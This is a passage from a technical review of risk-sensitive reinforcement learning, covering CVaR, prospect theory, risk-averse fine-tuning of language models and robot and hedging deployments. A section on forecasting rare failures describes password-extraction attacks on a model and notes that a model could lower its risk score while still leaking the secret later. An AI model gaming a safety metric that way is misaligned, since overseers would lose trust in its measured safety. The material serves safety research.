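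Overweighting rare events makes estimation harder. If the weighting function has a bounded slope, the number of episodes that guarantees an error below ε grows as 1/ε². Tversky and Kahneman's function is infinitely steep at zero, so that number grows as about 1/ε^3.3. Halving the guaranteed error then takes about ten times as many episodes, instead of four times as many.

Prashanth and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated traffic lights and measured each driver's delay against the delay under fixed signal timings. The policy trained on CPT had a higher CPT value than one trained with the value function alone and one trained on average delay. However, the CPT policy was trained to maximize that same score, and the researchers didn't ask any drivers which policy they preferred.

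Lepel and Barakat replace the random nudges with a policy gradient. If ω is again the sum of log-probability gradients, the gradient of the CPT value is E[φ(G)ω], where for a gain g

$$\varphi(g) = \int_0^{v(g)} w'\big(P(v(G) > z)\big)\, dz$$

The integral for a loss is similar but has a minus sign. If the agent doesn't distort probabilities, φ(g) is v(g). Their method scaled better than SPSA as a grid task grew from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The analysis of its accuracy excludes the original weighting function because of the infinite slope, but covers versions with smoothed ends, which limit how much the rarest outcomes can be overweighted.

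In another test, agents chose between a sure −2 and an even chance of −5 or 0. The CPT agent gambled, while the risk-neutral and exponential-utility agents took the sure loss. Lepel and Barakat rightly present this as a success at reproducing human behaviour, but the gamble has a lower mean and a lower worst case than the sure loss.

In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Jared Markowitz and colleagues (2023) trained deep neural networks with an objective inspired by CPT. The agent ranks about 30 complete episodes by return and scales each one's effect on the policy by the slope of a weighting function at its rank. In simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, they compared the human weighting with a neutral one, an optimistic one and a moderately pessimistic one. Under the pessimistic weighting, an outcome at the 5th percentile counts for about twice its probability, and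 one at the 95th for about 0.4 times. This weighting gave higher total rewards and lower costs than the other three, including the human one. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that it made the agent explore more and kept it working on its weaknesses.

### Changing the prediction errors

An agent can also become risk-sensitive through its prediction errors, the gaps between its estimates and the targets in temporal-difference learning. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, transform these errors instead of the return. In the simplest version, the agent multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ. The estimate V for the short route settles where the two kinds of error balance:

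$$0.98\,(1-\kappa)(10 - V) = 0.02\,(1+\kappa)(V + 200)$$

This gives the mean, 5.8, when κ = 0 and −2.1 when κ = 0.5. The robot switches to the long route once κ exceeds about 0.09. V is an expectile, one of the elicitable coherent measures mentioned earlier. Over several steps, the agent applies the adjustment at each state, as in nested risk, so it can use a modified Bellman equation.

A later paper by Shen and co-authors, also called *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, applies a more general utility function to the errors. This distorts the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. With a suitable function, the agent treats gains and losses differently and distorts probabilities much as people do.

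### Distributions in the brain

Neuroscientists have long interpreted the activity of dopamine neurons as a prediction error. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney and colleagues proposed that these neurons scale positive and negative errors by different amounts. Each neuron's estimate would then settle at a different expectile, and the neurons together would encode a distribution of rewards. In recordings from mice, the reward size at which a neuron's response changed from negative to positive varied between neurons, as the theory predicts.

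Two studies from 2025 extended this work in mice. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet and colleagues) found that neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, encode the variance of rewards as well as the mean. One major cell type responded more to the upper tail of the distribution and another to the lower tail. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa and colleagues) found signs that dopamine neurons encode the timing of future rewards as well as their size. These findings do not show that the brain maximises CVaR or follows CPT, since even a risk-neutral agent can benefit from learning a distribution.

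### Fitting CVaR to human choices

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) tested whether CVaR can describe human choices in the two-step task, a standard experiment on planning. On each of 200 trials, a participant chooses between two options. Each option leads to one of two states with 70% probability and to the other with 30%. The participant then chooses again and receives a reward of 0 or 1. The probability of a reward drifts over time, so people are always somewhat uncertain about options they haven't tried recently.

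Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people from an existing dataset. Their model learns a mean and a variance for each option and favours options with a high CVaR, at a risk level fitted to each person. After a penalty for its two extra parameters, the model fitted slightly better on average than a risk-neutral model, but it fitted better for only 40.2% of participants. Many of those participants had a fitted risk level below 20%, which is strong risk aversion for such small stakes.

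When people stick with a familiar option after it starts to do badly, a risk-neutral model explains this as habit or slow learning, while the CVaR model explains it as a response to uncertainty about the alternative. The variance in the CVaR model represents uncertainty about the reward probabilities, so the results may reflect aversion to not knowing those probabilities more than aversion to chance. The study can't show whether CVaR or CPT describes people better, because Gagne and Dayan didn't fit CPT to the same choices and the task had no losses.

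They then compared three ways to apply CVaR over several steps. The fixed version recalculates CVaR at the same level in every state, the precommitted version maximises static CVaR from the start, and the nested version uses nested CVaR. The two-step task is too simple to distinguish them, so Gagne and Dayan simulated a grid where the agent can head for a goal worth 3 or quit for −2. Random slips push it towards a lava pit worth −15, and slips are twice as likely on the way to the goal. At a risk level of 18%, the precommitted agent always headed for the goal, the fixed agent set out for it but turned back after a slip, and the nested agent quit at once. The precommitted policy came from Chow's method, which Hau and colleagues later showed can miss the best policy. The study did not test people on the grid, so it remains open which of the three agents they resemble.

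### Should agents copy people?

The main argument for copying people is that a system should serve its users by their own standards. Commuters judge a delay against their usual journey, and a patient may care more about losing an ability than about gaining one. People may also find an agent easier to predict if it shares their attitude to risk. CPT gives rare disasters considerable weight. Under CPT, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million is equivalent to a sure loss of about 20, the same figure that CVaR gives at the 5% level.

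Prashanth and colleagues add that inflating small probabilities can allow for errors in the agent's model. Their example is a stock with a 0.1% chance of gaining 10,000, which is worth 10 on average. The argument is weak because CPT inflates the probabilities of rare gains as well as rare losses. With the published parameters, the agent would value this stock the same as a sure gain of 81. An agent that doubted its model would have more reason to value the stock below 10 than at 81.

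Coherent measures avoid this, and they also prevent the robot from reversing its choice about the tow truck. An agent that treats its target as a reference point could take larger risks whenever it falls behind, which would be dangerous in a car that is running late. Loss aversion may be a real preference that a designer should respect, but a choice that depends on how someone described the outcomes is harder to defend.

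There may also be no single human attitude to copy. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, cites evidence that measured loss aversion depends on the range of gains and losses. Chen also shows that a risk-neutral agent can behave in similar ways when ruin is permanent. In one task, the agent could gain 1 for certain or take a gamble worth 5.1 on average that sometimes lost 30. It took the sure gain whenever it was within 30 of ruin. In another task, where both options lost on average, it gambled when it was near ruin because only a win could delay ruin. Chen doesn't claim that this explains human behaviour, but a designer who includes ruin in the model can get caution near ruin without copying human biases.

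A designer can also use CPT to understand people without making it the agent's objective. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) warns that a system that learns from human choices may confuse what people value with how they weigh uncertainty. Suppose the robot's owner picks the long route because of loss aversion and overweighted probabilities. A system that assumed the owner was maximising the average would infer a crash penalty above 240, when the true penalty is 200. A system with a model of the owner's biases could recover the true penalty and plan with a coherent risk measure. Lepel and Barakat warn that such models could also help someone manipulate users.

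## What changes when the agent is a language model?

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare sampled answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. The language model then answers many prompts, and training raises its average score minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

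If we treat text generation as an MDP, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is the old text with the new token added. Once the prompt is given, the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling of tokens, whereas for the delivery robot it came from the road.

### Prompts, answers and scoring errors

A bad outcome can come from an unusual prompt, from an unlucky sample, or from a reward model that gives a harmful answer a high score. Suppose 1% of the prompts to an assistant are hostile. The assistant gives a harmful answer to 10% of the hostile prompts and to 0.01% of the ordinary ones. The reward model gives harmful answers −9 and all others 1. At a risk level of 1%, the value then depends on how the designer defines the tail:

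| What the 1% refers to | Value |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain average) | 0.99 |
| The worst answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.80 |
| The worst prompts, each judged by its average answer | 0.00 |
| The worst answers to all prompts pooled together | −0.10 |

Averaging the CVaRs of individual prompts lets good results on ordinary prompts offset bad ones on hostile prompts. Computing a single CVaR over the pooled results from all prompts prevents this.

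Suppose that another 1% of answers recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine in a friendly, confident tone, and the reward model gives them a score of 1 as well. The values in the table stay the same. Lowering the risk level doesn't help, because CVaR averages only the lowest scores and these answers have high ones.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapt the CVaR policy gradient to RLHF, with the tail pooled across prompts. They object to methods that limit only the average harmfulness of a model's answers, because harmless answers can then offset harmful ones. In each round of training, their algorithm samples a batch of prompts, generates an answer to each, and updates the model only on the lowest-scoring answers in the batch.

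To avoid blindness to success, training follows the soft-risk schedule of Greenberg and colleagues, which gradually narrows each batch to its worst answers. Training also starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that it produces some good answers from the beginning. The updates use PPO, which compares returns with a learned value estimate instead of the VaR, so the guarantees for the exact CVaR gradient don't carry over directly.

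Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. It had to continue film reviews from IMDB in a positive tone, and to continue Wikipedia comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts among 5,000 test prompts, where higher is better:

| Task | GPT-2 | Fine-tuned on good text | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
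|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −2.61 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on IMDB varied a good deal across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the IMDB score rose from −1.51 to −1.11. Chaudhary and colleagues report that risk-averse training also beat RLHF over all prompts, with the largest lead on the most negative ones. It slightly reduced fluency. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a fixed set of well-written text is under a model, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on IMDB.

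These are averages over the hardest prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst single answers were. The risk levels were also moderate, since even the worst 20% of a batch contains many ordinary failures and few catastrophic ones. In a comparison of settings on IMDB, lowering the final level from 40% to 20% raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

The examples also show that a review can get a better sentiment score while contradicting itself. One review began by calling a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continued by calling the acting "fantastic". The sentiment classifier gave this continuation 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the RLHF model's continuation, so the tail improved by the measure used in training.

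### One model for many risk levels

A model trained this way has a fixed degree of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can ask for more caution in medical advice than in fiction. They use the CVaR of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts.

During training, the algorithm draws prompts and risk levels at random and samples several answers for each pair. A second network predicts the threshold η in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula from the prompt and the risk level. The language model has five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, which control how tokens influence one another. A small network mixes these sets according to the risk level. This increases the number of parameters by about 1%.

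Liu and colleagues trained the model at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at levels in between. Their main results are for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. On a task that required harmless answers to prompts from 19 categories of harm, the CVaR of the safety score was:

| Model | Tested at 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
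| Starting model, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Trained at 90% only | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained at 10% only | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

The single adjustable model almost matches a set of separately trained ones, but so does the most cautious model, which was trained only at 10%. The 10% model scores at most 0.06 below the adjustable one, while results varied by about 0.2 between training runs. An operator could therefore use the 10% model at every setting on this task. The adjustable model was more clearly useful on IMDB, where it scored 0.90 at 80%, compared with 0.79 for the model trained at 10%, although the variation between runs was again larger than the gap.

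It may seem odd that training at 90% gave a worse result at 80% than training at 10% did. The objective helps to explain it. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the score after subtracting the drift penalty:

$$G = r - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model and λ is the weight on drift. Suppose that λ = 1 and that the starting model gives a harmful answer, with a score of −3, 10% of the time and otherwise a harmless one, with a score of 0. The policy with the highest average G gives the harmful answer 0.55% of the time. This is about 18 times less often than the starting model does, so the drift term adds log 18 ≈ 2.9 to the harmful answer's score, and its G is about −0.1. G is also about −0.1 for the harmless answer.

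Since G is the same for every answer, its CVaR equals its mean at every risk level. No policy has a higher mean, and CVaR cannot exceed the mean, so this policy is optimal at every risk level. This holds for any scores, as long as the model can represent any distribution of answers. The same policy is also optimal for a pooled tail, because the model can use a different distribution of answers for each prompt. The differences in the table must therefore come from the limits of a small network and its training, which is a reason to expect the risk level to matter less in larger models.

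A designer could make the risk level matter by applying CVaR to the score alone and subtracting the average drift afterwards. In the example, with CVaR at 5%, the best policy would then almost never give the harmful answer.

Liu and colleagues also used a different language model, Gemma 4, to rate the safety of the answers. Its ratings favoured the separately trained models over the adjustable one in 49% to 56% of comparisons across the three tasks, so the two are close by this measure as well. This check reduces the dependence on a single reward model, but both models may make the same errors in judging safety. Liu and colleagues call reward models imperfect proxies for human judgement and leave open how an operator should choose the risk level. They also warn that someone could misuse the setting to make a model less cautious, and recommend limiting its range.

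### Reward models that output a distribution

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which hides disagreement between the people who rated it. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) proposes using quantile regression, the technique behind QR-DQN, to learn a distribution of scores for each answer, and using that distribution to make RLHF risk-aware.

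Suppose every rater gives a plain answer 6. Nine in ten give a joke 8, and the rest find it cruel and give it −8. The joke has the higher average, 6.4, but its CVaR at 20% is 0, so a designer who maximizes CVaR at that level would train the model to prefer the plain answer.

This helps only if some of the ratings are low. If no rater notices that a recommended dose is dangerous, the whole learned distribution is high. Like learned return distributions, the predicted quantiles are unreliable for answers unlike any in the training data.

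### Learning directly from preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty at each token for drift from the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence between the starting model's next-token probabilities and the trained model's, but replaces the average with CVaR or the entropic risk measure, so a few large changes can count for more.

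In tests on film reviews and on 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, the method usually predicted people's preferences at least as well as earlier methods, with less drift. On AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers in pairs, the better of its two versions had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for DPO.

The risk in this method is that the model loses abilities or changes its behaviour too much, which is different from the risk of harm to users. If the starting model sometimes gives dangerous advice, staying close to it preserves that advice, however the designer weights the changes.

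KTO, which Ethayarajh and co-authors published in 2024 as *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, takes its idea of risk from prospect theory. Zhang and colleagues describe it as fitting the way people judge uncertain outcomes, and note that it works on whole answers instead of tokens. KTO scored 50.2% in the same AlpacaEval test. Because KTO models human judgement, a good fit to people's preferences is no evidence that the worst answers from a model trained with it are less harmful.

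### Seeking the best of several attempts

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so one correct attempt out of many may be enough. Researchers measure success in this setting by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Standard training can raise pass@1 but make the attempts so similar that, for large k, pass@k falls below the starting model's.

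Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, respond with exponential utility turned the other way. The model maximises

$$\frac{1}{b} \log E\big[e^{b r}\big], \qquad b > 0$$

which is the entropic risk measure with β = −b. It lies between the mean reward at small b and the highest possible reward at large b. In training, each attempt's effect on the model is proportional to its advantage, and the only change needed is to replace the usual advantage, the reward minus the average reward, with

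$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{e^{b r}}{E[e^{b r}]} - 1\right)$$

In an example with b = 2, a model attempts a problem 16 times and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 2.14 instead of the usual 0.94. If only one attempt is wrong, its advantage is −0.43 instead of −0.94. The model therefore learns more from a rare success on a hard problem and less from a rare mistake on an easy one.

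Across five models and six sets of mathematics problems, this raised pass@32 by about 4 percentage points on average compared with the standard method, while pass@1 stayed about the same or improved. With one 7-billion-parameter model, 8% of problems that the standard method never solved were now solved at least occasionally, while 3% went from being solved at least occasionally to never. But 3% of the problems that the standard method always solved now had occasional errors, while 1% went from occasional errors to none. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses pass@k as the reward and likewise reports a higher pass@k without a loss in pass@1.

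Occasional errors are harmless if the checker discards them, unless the attempts themselves have real effects, such as deleting files or sending messages. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing damage, 32 independent attempts have a 3.2% chance of causing it at least once, even if one of them solves the problem.

### Forecasting rare failures

Even with a well-designed objective, the developer can't be sure how bad the worst failure will be. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred such prompts. In 2025, Jones and co-authors proposed estimating such failures by extrapolation. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain the method and train models to make its forecasts more accurate.

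The method gives each test prompt a risk score, where higher is worse:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Here p is the probability of the unwanted response, which can be measured even when it is too small for the response to appear in a sample. The forecaster plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line, and extends it. Suppose one test prompt in 100 scores −3 or more and one in 10,000 scores −2 or more, where a score of −2 means p is about 0.06%. On the fitted line, each hundredfold increase in the number of prompts adds 1 to the highest score, so the worst prompt in a million should score about −1 (p = 6.6%) and the worst in a hundred million about 0 (p = 37%).

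The forecast fails when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They defined p as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Training can make a model safer without correcting the forecast. If it lowers every score but keeps the same bend in the tail, a straight line will still miss the worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore use the forecast's error as a training loss. At each step, they randomly split the training prompts into a small test set and a much larger set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small set, measure its squared errors on the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce those errors.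 A model could also match a pessimistic forecast by becoming more dangerous, so they block any part of the update that would raise a risk score. They also penalize drift.

The first test of this method was a game in which a model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. About 0.3% of prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained some. Training with this method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. Both kinds of training cut the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so either model is safe against these attacks and the forecast is of little practical use.

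A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, is a more useful test. It reduced the forecast error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Another experiment used a small network as the agent in a grid with rare traps, and the risk score was how far its return fell, on average, below the best possible return. There, the main version reduced the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for higher return reduced it by a factor of 15. After a simple correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for the main version and 26 for ordinary training.

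The training data included the rare attacks and traps, so the model could learn to make those dangers predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of the kinds it had trained on. They also warn that a model may lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could learn to reveal the password later. They checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. Neither the model trained for predictability nor the one trained only to lower the risk ever leaked it.

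## Where have risk-averse agents been put to use?

Almost all the agents described so far ran in simulators, which test a method against dangers that the simulator's designer programmed. Tests on real hardware or historical data can include dangers that nobody programmed, but they usually cover few runs. Routine use over months or years gives rare events time to occur.

| System | How it chooses actions | Aim | Evidence |
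|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hedging | Learned policy | Better tail | Simulated markets |
| Lim and Malik's option traders | Learned policy | Better tail | Historical prices |
| Driving agents | Mostly learned policies | Better tail | Simulation |
| ANYmal walking robot | Learned policy | Adjustable caution | Hardware, 45 attempts |
| STEP | Planning | Better tail | Hardware, field tests and a competition |
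| EVORA | Planning with a learned terrain model | Better tail | Hardware |
| Loon's balloons | Learned policy | Better average | Real flights |
| GT Sophy | Learned policy | Better average | Video game |

This evidence on risk-averse learned policies goes no further than hardware tests and historical data. Hau and colleagues also list liver transplant timing, HIV treatment, drones and the sale of investments as domains for risk-averse reinforcement learning, but research on a domain doesn't show that the method is used there. The HIV experiments described earlier, for example, used simulated patients. Bank regulation routinely uses CVaR to measure the risk of a bank's positions, but not to choose them.

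### Deep hedging

A bank that sells an option owes the buyer a payment that depends on future prices. It can offset this risk by trading the underlying share and related contracts. The standard method uses a mathematical model that assumes trading is continuous and free to calculate how much of each to hold. Real trades cost money, so traders adjust the results by hand.

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in the original *Deep Hedging*, replaced this calculation with neural networks. On each trading day, a network receives market data and the current holdings, and decides how many units of each instrument to hold until the next day. When the option expires, the bank's total profit is

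$$G = p - Z + \sum_k \delta_k \cdot (S_{k+1} - S_k) - C$$

where p is the price the buyer paid, Z is the payment owed, δ_k and S_k are the holdings and prices on day k, and C is the cost of trading. Training adjusts the networks to maximise the CVaR or the entropic value of G over many simulated price paths. For CVaR, it adjusts the threshold η in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at the same time. Since the program can calculate how G changes with each holding, it doesn't have to discover good trades by trial and error.

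In the main test, the networks hedged an option over 30 days in a market with randomly changing volatility. They could trade the share and a contract on its variance. The benchmark was the standard model's hedge, which would have matched the option's payout perfectly if trading had been continuous. When trading was free and the risk level was 50%, the networks chose almost the same holdings as the benchmark and performed about as well. This suggests that the training works but doesn't show an advantage over the standard hedge. Buehler and colleagues report that the networks beat it when trades have a cost, which is the situation they designed the method for.

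The risk level strongly affected the price. The option's average payout was 1.69. To bring its CVaR up to zero, the bank would have to charge 1.94 at a risk level of 50% and 3.49 at a level of 1%. The networks trained at 1% had smaller extreme losses than those trained at 50%, but a larger average hedging error. In another test, the option's payout rose from nothing to its maximum as the share price went from 100 to 101. More risk-averse networks changed their holdings more gradually, as if the payout began to rise below 100. Practitioners call this adjustment a barrier shift.

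All these results come from simulated prices, as do those of the later hedging experiments with extreme value theory. Lim and Malik did test their option-trading agents on real share prices, but only briefly.

Some of the researchers behind deep hedging worked at the bank J.P. Morgan, although the 2018 paper says that it doesn't necessarily reflect the bank's views. In 2022, Murray and colleagues, some of them also at J.P. Morgan, wrote that managing such portfolios was still "heavily dependent on human decision making". They also pointed out that the original method trains its networks for one portfolio and one degree of risk aversion, so a trading desk would have to retrain them after every new trade. *Deep Bellman Hedging* (2022) cites a US patent filing by Buehler, Moussu and Wood for a method of optimising hedging strategies. The filing indicates commercial interest but doesn't establish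 that a trading desk relies on the method.

### A walking robot with adjustable caution

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They wrote that the controllers deployed on legged robots at the time didn't model risk explicitly. Their critic learns the quantiles of the return, as in QR-DQN, and a risk measure turns these into a single value for each state. PPO then uses these values to improve the policy.

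They used the Wang risk measure, which comes from insurance. It gives the worst fraction τ of outcomes a total weight of

$$g(\tau) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \beta\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With β = 0, the result is the mean. With β = 1.5, the worst 5% of outcomes get 44% of the weight and the best half get 7%, so the delivery robot's short route would be worth about −51. For positive β, this is a spectral risk measure. Negative values of β favour good outcomes. (The paper's table of hardware results reverses the sign.) The policy takes β as an input, so an operator can change it while the robot is walking.

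In a simulated obstacle course, the robot on its cautious setting descended steep stairs safely on every attempt but did not attempt to climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. On its risk-seeking setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on most attempts at the stairs and often crashed in the pit. In a larger simulated test, fewer episodes ended early with more caution, but the robot tracked the commanded speed less accurately. Schneider and colleagues trained each version only once for that comparison. The version that used CVaR scored worst, perhaps because CVaR ignores part of the distribution and makes training less stable.

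They then told the real robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 metres per second. The table gives the number of times it refused, tried and failed, or succeeded:

| Setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

These counts come from the published percentages, which fit eight attempts per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one. In the paper's text, the two numbers are reversed.

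On the 41 cm step, all six refusals came from the cautious setting. If the cautious and neutral settings were really alike, the chance of all six falling in the cautious group would be about 0.2%, so caution clearly changed the robot's behaviour. Refusing was sensible, because the robot never climbed that step under any setting. On the 27 cm step, the risk-seeking setting did best, with five successes in eight attempts. The cautious setting failed four times and the neutral one six times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A failure means only that the robot didn't get up the step, so the experiment doesn't measure falls or damage.

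It is also unclear exactly what the policy optimises, because training applies the risk measure separately at each state, much like the greedy rule that Lim and Malik criticised. Schneider and colleagues leave open how the choice of risk measure affects the policy and how well the learned distribution matches the true one. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) continues work on risk-aware walking robots and adds a bandit algorithm, a method that learns from experience which of several options works best.

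### Planning a path through caves

Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, used CVaR to guide robots over rough ground. STEP is a planning system, so its policy doesn't come from reinforcement learning. It works in four stages:

1. It builds a map from laser scans and divides the ground into cells.
2. It estimates a cost for each cell and how uncertain that cost is. The cost reflects dangers such as collisions, steep slopes and slippery ground.
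3. It searches for a long-range path with a low CVaR of cost.
4. It plans the next few movements in detail, within the limits of the robot's speed, tilt and steering.

If a cell's cost is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its CVaR at the 5% level is μ + 2.06σ. A cell with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a CVaR of 0.51, just above the 0.5 that marks risky ground on the system's maps. At the 90% level, its CVaR is 0.32. (The paper uses the opposite convention, in which a level near 1 is the most cautious.) As the robot gets closer and sees the cell better, σ shrinks and the cell may become acceptable.

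STEP uses nested CVaR. With normally distributed costs, the nested value of a path is the sum of its cells' CVaRs, which makes planning fast. However, the result is overly conservative, as is usual with nested risk measures. For a path of 100 cells with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1, nested CVaR at the 5% level adds 20.6 to the expected cost, while static CVaR would add only 2.1.

Fan and colleagues first ran 50 simulations with random maps and a goal 8 metres away. The planner took long detours at cautious settings and shorter paths at settings close to the mean. In the field, a wheeled Husky robot explored two levels of an abandoned subway, an area of about 200 by 100 metres. A four-legged Spot robot covered 420 metres of a lava tube in 24 minutes and safely reached every goal it received. The team's earlier planner ignored uncertainty and had often switched back and forth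 between plans as noisy data made obstacles appear and disappear.

A later paper also called *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version used in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground. The course had narrow corridors, a cluttered warehouse, stairs, a passage full of pipes and debris, a low cave entrance, and a small limestone cave with loose rocks. Dixit and colleagues report that the robot planned safe paths and got through the hazards in all of these places. They give no count of attempts or accidents, and no results for a risk-neutral planner on the same course.

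When STEP's planner can't find a path within its risk limit, it gradually allows more risk until it finds one. This is reasonable for a robot that is already trapped, but it allows the most risk when the robot is in trouble. The extended version has emergency behaviours that override the planner, such as backing up when the robot tilts too far. It doesn't predict moving obstacles, so it can't plan to avoid falling debris.

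The RAI Institute describes EVORA, which learns how much grip different kinds of terrain give, plans with the CVaR of that grip, and avoids terrain unlike its training data. In simulation and on wheeled and four-legged robots, it navigated better than planners that assumed no slipping, used the average grip, or optimised the worst-case expected cost.

A planner that uses the average grip isn't quite risk-neutral, though, because it can underestimate the average travel time. Suppose a robot on grass moves at either 10% or 90% of its commanded speed, with equal probability. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, a planner using the average grip of 50% would predict that 10 metres takes 20 seconds. The crossing actually takes either 100 seconds or 11, which averages about 56. EVORA's advantage over this planner could therefore come partly from avoiding this error and not only from caution.

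### Driving

Driving is a common example in this field, but the driving results described earlier all come from simulations, including Greenberg and colleagues' car-following game and Pan and colleagues' adversarially trained racing agent. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll on risk-sensitive automated driving with distributional reinforcement learning.

Tests in simulated traffic can show that an agent keeps a longer distance when the car ahead brakes hard. They give much weaker evidence about accidents on public roads, because the simulation's designer decides how often other drivers brake and which mistakes they make. Hau and colleagues also found a flaw in a planning method, Chow's decomposition, that affects an application to automated vehicles.

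### Distributional critics without caution

Two of the best-known applications of distributional reinforcement learning, Loon's balloon navigation and the racing agent GT Sophy, used it to improve average performance. Loon provided internet access from high-altitude balloons, which steered by rising or sinking into different winds. GT Sophy beat champion players of the video game Gran Turismo. Schneider and colleagues list balloon navigation, robot soccer and grasping objects in a laboratory as successful real-world uses of distributional methods. They describe GT Sophy's algorithm as an adaptation of DSAC, a distributional actor-critic that can also learn risk-averse policies.

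These systems show that distributional critics can work in demanding tasks, but they provide little evidence about risk aversion, because an agent with such a critic can still maximise its mean return. GT Sophy also races in a simulator, where the only consequence of a crash is lost time.

Worst-case control has a stronger practical record. Wang and Chapman write that engineers have applied it in aerospace "with tremendous success". It works best when engineers know how large the disturbances can get, which is harder to know on a city street or in a financial market.

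### The missing comparison

None of the hardware tests above compares accident rates between a risk-averse learned policy and a risk-neutral one on the same task. The ANYmal test comes closest, since it ran the same policy at three levels of caution, but the robot made only seven or eight attempts at each step per setting.

A useful trial would need far more runs. Suppose caution halves the accident rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 runs with each agent. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, they would need about 47,000. Hedging is easier to test because both agents can trade on the same historical prices without losing real money, but the record contains few market crashes.

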